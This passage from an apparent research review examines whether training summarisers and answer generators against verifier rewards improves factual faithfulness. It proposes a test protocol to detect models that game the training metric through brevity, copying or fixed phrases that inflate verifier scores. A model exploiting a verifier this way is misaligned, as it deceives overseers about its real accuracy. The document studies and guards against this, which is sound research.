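A few studies report both the score they trained on and a separate one. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) rewarded a summariser when an entailment model judged that its summary followed from the article. On XSum, the entailment score rose from 63.9 with ordinary training to 83.2, while Q², a metric based on questions and answers, rose from 41.1 to 48.4. Training therefore closed 53% of the gap to a perfect entailment score and 12% of the gap on Q². The summaries also became slightly shorter (from 21.7 words to 20.1) and copied slightly more (overlap rose from 68.9% to 72.1%), so even the smaller gain may partly reflect brevity and copying.

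For the re-ranking by Wan and colleagues on XSum, the same calculation gives 22% for FactCC, one of the metrics they ranked by, and 11% for human judgments. The scales differ, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but in both studies the gain on the separate check was at most half the apparent gain.

The verifiers used in training and testing can also be incompletely separated. Chen and colleagues used different models to check claims in the two stages, but both followed the VeriScore procedure of extracting claims and searching the web for evidence, so they could share blind spots. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) shows that such blind spots can be shallow, since adding a fixed phrase to a summary raised its score on some metrics. If both verifiers give higher scores for such a phrase, the second can't reveal that the generator learned it from the first.

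In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using various verifiers to score the answers against lists of criteria. Three frontier models from different companies then judged the results. By their ratings, the best low-cost verifier, a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, produced 95% of the improvement that the best verifier in each test did. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, though, so it may do less well on new tasks.

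A verifier's agreement with the judges on fixed answers didn't reliably predict which verifier would train the best model. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with them more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.37 on medical questions after training with GPT-OSS and 0.46 after training with Grok. When Qwen3 acted as its own verifier, it did worse on the harder medical questions than with no training. Plesner and colleagues warn that the three judges may share biases. The criteria also cover much more than whether a source supports the answer.

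Human comparisons are less common. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) reports a test in which people saw pairs of summaries of 150 XSum articles in random order and chose the more faithful one, or called them equal. They preferred summaries from the paper's method, which changes the training loss, over those from the standard loss and from a word-level version of loss truncation. The test left out pairs that shared more than 70% of their words, so the average benefit over all articles is probably smaller than these results suggest.

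### A test protocol

A convincing test needs a fresh set of sources that played no part in training, in selection or in the choice of thresholds. It can then proceed as follows:

1. Give the baseline the same resources. If re-scoring draws eight candidates, compare it with choosing the most typical of the same eight without a verifier. Compare a fine-tuned generator with one that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and with the original generator plus re-scoring.
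2. Match the length. Ask the original generator for outputs with as many claims as the new system writes. If its precision is then just as high, the new method has only taught the generator to be brief. Report overlap as well, and where it has risen, add a baseline that copies equally often.
3. Use a verifier that had no role in training or selection, preferably one that works in a different way.
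4. List the important facts in each source before anyone sees the outputs, and measure coverage against the list. Report precision, coverage, the answer rate and the accuracy on answered items separately.
5. Test general ability before and after training, on tasks unrelated to the sources, because training for faithfulness alone can lower it, as the HARPO experiments showed. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which proposed the binary retrieval-augmented rewards, relies on the usual penalty for moving far from the original model to limit such losses, but only a test can show whether the skills remain.
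6. Have people rate a random sample without knowing which system wrote each output. The 2023 study with the entailment reward offers a simple form. Three raters answer yes or no to whether a summary is understandable, supported by the source, focused on what matters and concise, and they mark any unsupported phrase. Detecting a fall in bad outputs from 20% to 10% takes about 200 outputs per system for an 80% chance of success, and a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900. Long answers from memory are expensive to check, at an estimated $4 each according to a figure that Chen and colleagues cite.
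7. Repeat the training at least three times with different random seeds, and report every result. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained twice with the exact score, the two models reached 0.838 and 0.905. That difference of 0.067 came from the random seed alone, and it is as large as many of the improvements that papers report from a single run.
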